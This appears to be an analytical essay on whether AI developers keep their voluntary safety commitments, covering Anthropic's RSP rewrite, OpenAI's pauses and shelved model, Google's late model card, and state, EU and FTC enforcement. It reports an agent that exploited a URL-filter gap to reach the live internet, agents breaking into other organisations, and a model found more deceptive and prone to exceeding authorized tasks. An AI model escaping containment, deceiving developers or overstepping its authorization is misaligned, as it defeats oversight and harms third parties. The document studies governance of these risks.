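Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 version, thinks the old policy forced Anthropic to do useful work. Making its models resistant to jailbreaks took cooperation from many departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, and other staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions. Cloud companies that sold access to the models also had to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes the models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether this was worth the effort.

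Karnofsky expected the next levels to work less well. They would have required Anthropic to protect its weights from attackers backed by governments, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. This created the pressure he described to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the standards would then not yet apply.

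Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company could backfire. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, and to make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire. He compares this to a game in which the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw. Anthropic also still had no compelling evidence that the risk it was guarding against was high, nine months after activating ASL-3 and despite a well-funded controlled trial. A company that stopped as soon as it could not rule out danger would have little evidence to persuade a skeptical government.

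He thinks a pause would be wise in some circumstances and has written a private document about them, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough to promise a pause. He says the RSP idea was meant to make companies work harder on safety and to test practices that governments could later require. A voluntary pause was never a main goal, he says, and METR's original proposal allowed for escape clauses.

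In the policy, Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change and said that careful companies that fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. It kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitment but turned stronger protections, such as security against most state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. A few commitments to delay now depended on what competitors did.

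### What employees had told people

Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had benefited from it. Zvi collects their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky later considered that security requirement out of reach.

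Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly rebuked someone who complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, saying that the conditions were very clear and quoting the commitment. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had been explaining where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move.

Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks critics took that exchange out of context, but he accepts much of their broader complaint. He says much of the 2023 text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment and counts himself among those at fault.

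Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that Anthropic used its apparently firm promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agrees that the RSP played some role in recruitment. Karnofsky thinks the claims that people relied on the promise are partly true, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. Such evidence is hard to produce because people who took jobs at Anthropic usually had several reasons.

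Zvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. Still, Anthropic gained some of the promise's benefits in 2023 and then withdrew it before making all the sacrifices it required, much like the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

### Checking the arguments against the policy

Karnofsky may be right about what he and METR intended in 2023, but Anthropic's first policy went further. It had no escape clause for ordinary competition and explicitly ruled out competitors' conduct as an excuse. Anthropic could have published a conditional promise from the start, and critics would have had much less to complain about.

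The critics' case also has a weakness. The first policy described how the board could change it, so the company always had the power to change its promise. A careful reader could have predicted the outcome. Well before the rewrite, one commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause, and doubted that the company would pause until it had adequate safeguards.

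Two GovAI analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative about Anthropic's policy rewrite at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. They value the new Risk Reports and note that the company did not lower any existing protections. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals.

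Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three choices. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause, or drop the pledge openly, which they prefer. However, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It could therefore have kept the pledge until its safeguards fell short, and used the escape clause only if a competitor's conduct then justified it. Karnofsky considered something similar and said it would not obviously have been wrong, though he leaned against it. Waiting would have kept the pressure on Anthropic to prepare, but also to understate what its models could do.

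No incident explains the rewrite, and government pressure is not a good explanation either. Anthropic was in a confrontation with the US Department of War around the same time, but Thomas says staff were already discussing something like the new policy in January 2025. Commercial interest is harder to separate from sincere belief, because Anthropic believes that staying at the forefront helps it make AI safer, and staying there also makes its owners and employees rich. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The company's stated reasons may be honest, but it would have had a strong incentive to reach the same conclusion even if those reasons were wrong.

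Zvi promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks in late 2026, but it had already dropped its general 2023 pledge to pause. Its leaders' judgment in that case therefore explains the delay better than the pledge does.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

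OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to working out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It set up a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the requests.

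The figure was less precise than it looked. If OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly over four years, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 5% of its mid-2023 supply each year, which would have become a small share of the total as the company bought more chips. But OpenAI published neither the total nor the team's share, so outsiders could not check even this weaker version of the promise. Commercial interest is the most likely explanation, since OpenAI could not use the team's chips for its products or its next model. The people best placed to notice a breach were employees, whose strongest form of protest was to resign.

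### A clause about careless competitors

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a new version in April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's.

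OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one Anthropic created in 2024, because it applies only after a competitor's release, while Anthropic could act when a competitor was about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI would itself judge whether each condition held, and "more protective" is a low standard if the competitor has almost no protections. Like Anthropic's clause, OpenAI's protects the company from losing business by being careful alone. Commercial interest therefore explains it well, though the fear of leaving the lead to a reckless developer may be sincere.

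### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its staff's access to a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had failed during use in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access because of these failures and then built new tests from them. A policy that relied only on the existing tests would not have triggered the pause.

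The break-in at Hugging Face came to light the same month. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, it strengthened its training and testing environments and extended its monitoring. It continued training and testing at a smaller scale while its largest planned run remained on hold, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

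Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new system requires an automated monitor to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they must pause the training run or test, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

The Preparedness Framework probably influenced OpenAI's decisions that month too. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, a level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. It then extended monitoring from training and testing to all other use of Astra with tools. But the framework had existed for years without producing such a pause, so the Hugging Face break-in better explains the timing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to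 act after the break-in, because few businesses would buy an agent from a company whose agents had broken into someone else's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the misbehavior that might require such a pause. That may have been true, but Anthropic, as a competitor, had an interest in saying so. Axios added that neither company was stopping altogether.

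OpenAI paused again on September 20. It had asked an agent to find information about a person using an offline copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to reach other search engines. Those attempts failed, but it later found a gap in the filter for website addresses and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

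OpenAI stopped that training run and soon paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalized the behavior. The wider pause lasted until October 1.

An incident clearly caused this pause, but a written document helped determine how broad it was. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument for why its training was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption proved false, the company could no longer rely on the argument for its other runs. The safety case wasn't legally binding, but it made the failure harder to treat as a problem with one agent.

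### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorized.

Of OpenAI's costly decisions in 2026, this one is the best evidence that an internal standard can hold back a product. OpenAI gave test results as its reason, not an accident involving this model or a government order. But incidents in the previous months had made everyone at the company more alert to this kind of failure. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back even without a safety standard.

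The Preparedness Framework explains less of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Its thresholds concern what a model is able to do, such as carry out a cyberattack, but the reported problem was how the model tended to behave, so outsiders could not have used the thresholds to predict the decision. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

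### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google broke, or at least interpreted loosely, a promise that was much easier to keep. In July 2023 it told the White House that it would publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model it released to the public. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report. Within days anyone could use the model for free.

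Google published a six-page model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed one at the end of the month. Google said that the first release had been experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

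The promise set no deadline and did not define a release, so Google could offer this defense. The defense is weak because a model can do the same harm under an "experimental" label if the public can use it. Commercial interest is the most plausible explanation for the delay. Google was competing to release the best model, and waiting for the report would have held up the release by a few weeks. Writing a report is far easier than pausing a training run, so the delay is a bad sign for how Google would treat a more demanding promise.

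The criticism may have helped prompt Google DeepMind to publish a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November. But by then California had passed its law on frontier models and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI had begun to apply, so Google also had legal reasons to improve its documentation.

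## When can a regulator or court enforce a company's own promise?

Google's 2023 promise to the White House was voluntary, and no American law let an agency fine the company just for publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late. But a voluntary statement can become a legal duty. Suppose the heater maker advertises that its casings never exceed 70°C, and they reach 95°C. A consumer agency can sue it for deceiving customers, investors can sue if it misled them about the fault, and a shop that wrote the limit into its contract can sue for breach. If a statute requires heater makers to publish a limit and keep to it, the state can fine the company even if no customer read the limit.

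### Customers, investors and contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The agency has long used this power to hold companies to their own privacy policies.

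The FTC has acted against a company for changing its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had told customers it would not share their personal information. It then rented the information to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

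Gateway still held information that customers had given it under the old promise. Someone who subscribed to Claude because Anthropic had promised to pause would have a weaker case, since the pledge probably had little to do with what they were buying. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm have bought nothing from its developer.

Investors can use securities law, which forbids misleading them about important facts. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing had called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The commission said Boeing and Muilenburg knew at the time that MCAS, a flight-control function, posed a safety problem. Neither admitted nor denied the findings.

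Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague assurances, such as a statement that safety comes first. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for an important false statement in its prospectus, even if the error was innocent. But securities law protects investors' money, so if a company openly weakens a safety rule and its share price rises, investors have no loss to sue over.

A contract can cover almost any safety promise, but the company has to make the promise to someone who gives something in return. A policy on a website rarely meets that condition. A hospital could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to keep certain filters running, and could then sue if the developer switched them off. But the hospital could also drop the requirement in exchange for a discount. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is harder to undo this way because a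 public official has to consent to any change.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

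A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protections, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the protections must be. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, about every three months.

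A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

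Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a rating like the "very low" risk Anthropic published in February 2026, before it knew its filters were off on the contractor platforms. The exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework, so a company that broke its framework could still be fined even if it honestly believed it was following it.

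Under SB 53, a company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It doesn't need anyone's consent or have to give advance notice. The law therefore discourages a company from breaking a promise but does little to keep it from amending one.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

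- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

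The developer has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports, but the office will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's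 general whistleblower law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses many of the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new state office can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register and help pay for the office. By late November 2026 the registration portal was open and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

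The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the law's requirements another way.

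Under the safety chapter, a company writes its own framework and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must cover four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks to be within that level. Independent evaluators normally have to take part. The European Commission adds that companies must consider how autonomously a model can act and how people will use it in agents.

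| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
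| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new state office | European Commission |

The European code lets a company choose how much risk to accept, but a regulator can check its work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test a model itself. The company must then provide access, including to source code if asked, or face a fine. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a developer with $10 billion in sales, the highest European fine would be $300 million, which is much harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

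Federal law could also override the American laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to block state rules while doing nothing at the federal level, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

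### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

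According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

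A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant on the day of the release. If the court had to accept OpenAI's later explanation, any company could reinterpret an inconvenient promise in the same document that announces its product. But OpenAI may also have meant what it now says and drafted the rule badly. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known.

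The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a bigger gap in SB 53. It didn't trigger the law's reporting or enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The hack was serious, but it fell outside the law's definition of an incident because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

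European regulators gained their enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, and sent their first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October they asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

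*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, Europe will have the same gap as California.

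### What the FTC could establish

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Axios reported later in October that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

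With those records, the FTC can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew, which readers of a redacted safety report can't do. Even if a company said nothing false, the agency could find that it acted unfairly if it caused substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Careless containment of an AI agent might qualify. But the FTC can't use consumer law to decide whether a company set its capability thresholds in the right place, and it can't show that a company misdescribed its containment if the company never described it.

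The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can negotiate an order that forbids further deception, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order can make a promise much costlier to break but still let the company choose who checks its compliance. Facebook accepted one in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order also required outside privacy assessments every two years. Facebook hired the assessors, who reported that its controls were working during a period when the company already knew that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained users' data.

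States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight more states sued in October. In August, a coalition of 15 states had demanded answers about the Hugging Face break-in. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published their letter, which said OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated.

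### Inspections and promises under the Clean Air Act

American air pollution law offers evidence on when companies keep promises to police themselves. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. If a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days (10 before 2000) and meets the other conditions, the agency waives the whole punitive part of the fine. If the company finds the violation some other way, the agency waives 75% of that part. The company must also take steps to prevent a repeat, so joining the program amounts to a promise of better self-policing.

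Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to self-regulate. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

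The finding that close monitoring matters is hard to dismiss. Regulators often inspect the facilities they trust least, and inspectors who look harder find more violations, both of which would make closely watched facilities look worse. The finding also fits what happened at Peach Bottom, where peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant. Monitoring might still matter less than it seems, because a facility that attracts inspectors after an unusually bad year may improve anyway.

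The result about threats suggests that raising SB 53's fines might do less than inspecting companies. A company that volunteers under threat may mainly want leniency, whereas one that volunteers without a threat may already intend to improve. California receives documents and incident reports but does not routinely inspect companies under SB 53. An earlier bill by Wiener would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

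States are adding other checks. Illinois law will require independent audits from the start of 2027, and a new center at Binghamton University will help New York review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California has passed a law on independent bodies that verify AI systems, and that its AI auditors will have to meet independence rules from 2029. An AI auditor may have only the company's own framework to check against, whereas an air pollution inspector can compare a smokestack's emissions with a limit the government set.

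### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

A company has good reason to write a vague promise if it can be fined for breaking a precise one. Suppose it promises to test its models every 90 days and misses 5% of the deadlines for innocent reasons. With four tests a year and a $1 million fine for each miss, it can expect to pay $200,000 a year (4 × 0.05 × $1 million). If it promises only to test "regularly", it will probably pay nothing. Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days in 2024, and a lawyer who knew that would be wary of putting another deadline in a legally binding document.

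Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as GovAI notes, and keeps its RSP as a voluntary document. OpenAI has made a similar split with its Frontier Governance Framework. This gives the objection some support, because if a company can put its more ambitious promises in a document the law doesn't cover, it can advertise them without risking a fine for breaking them.

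Keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework may not protect Anthropic completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the RSP arguably fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it, though a court would have to decide. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance framework, so Anthropic could break the law by misrepresenting its safeguards in a Risk Report.

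There is also little sign that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. The company rewrote the RSP less than two months after the law took effect, but its staff were already discussing something similar in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed the law. GovAI points out that the rewritten RSP, which is voluntary, no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic's legal framework still has to address all of these, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

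Enforceable rules can also require promises from companies that would otherwise make none. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published a framework, and any of them that meets SB 53's size thresholds now has to write one and follow it. Such rules may lead the least careful companies to promise more in their legal documents and the most careful to promise less. Lawmakers can limit that reduction by setting a minimum, as the European code does by listing risks that every signatory must assess.

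A company may even welcome a stricter rule if it also binds competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, though it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Its proposal would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents such as break-ins, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, says the added costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about costs when it opposed the law. Limiting the new duties to large developers would spare most start-ups, but a competitor with just over $500 million in revenue would still find them much harder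 to afford than OpenAI.
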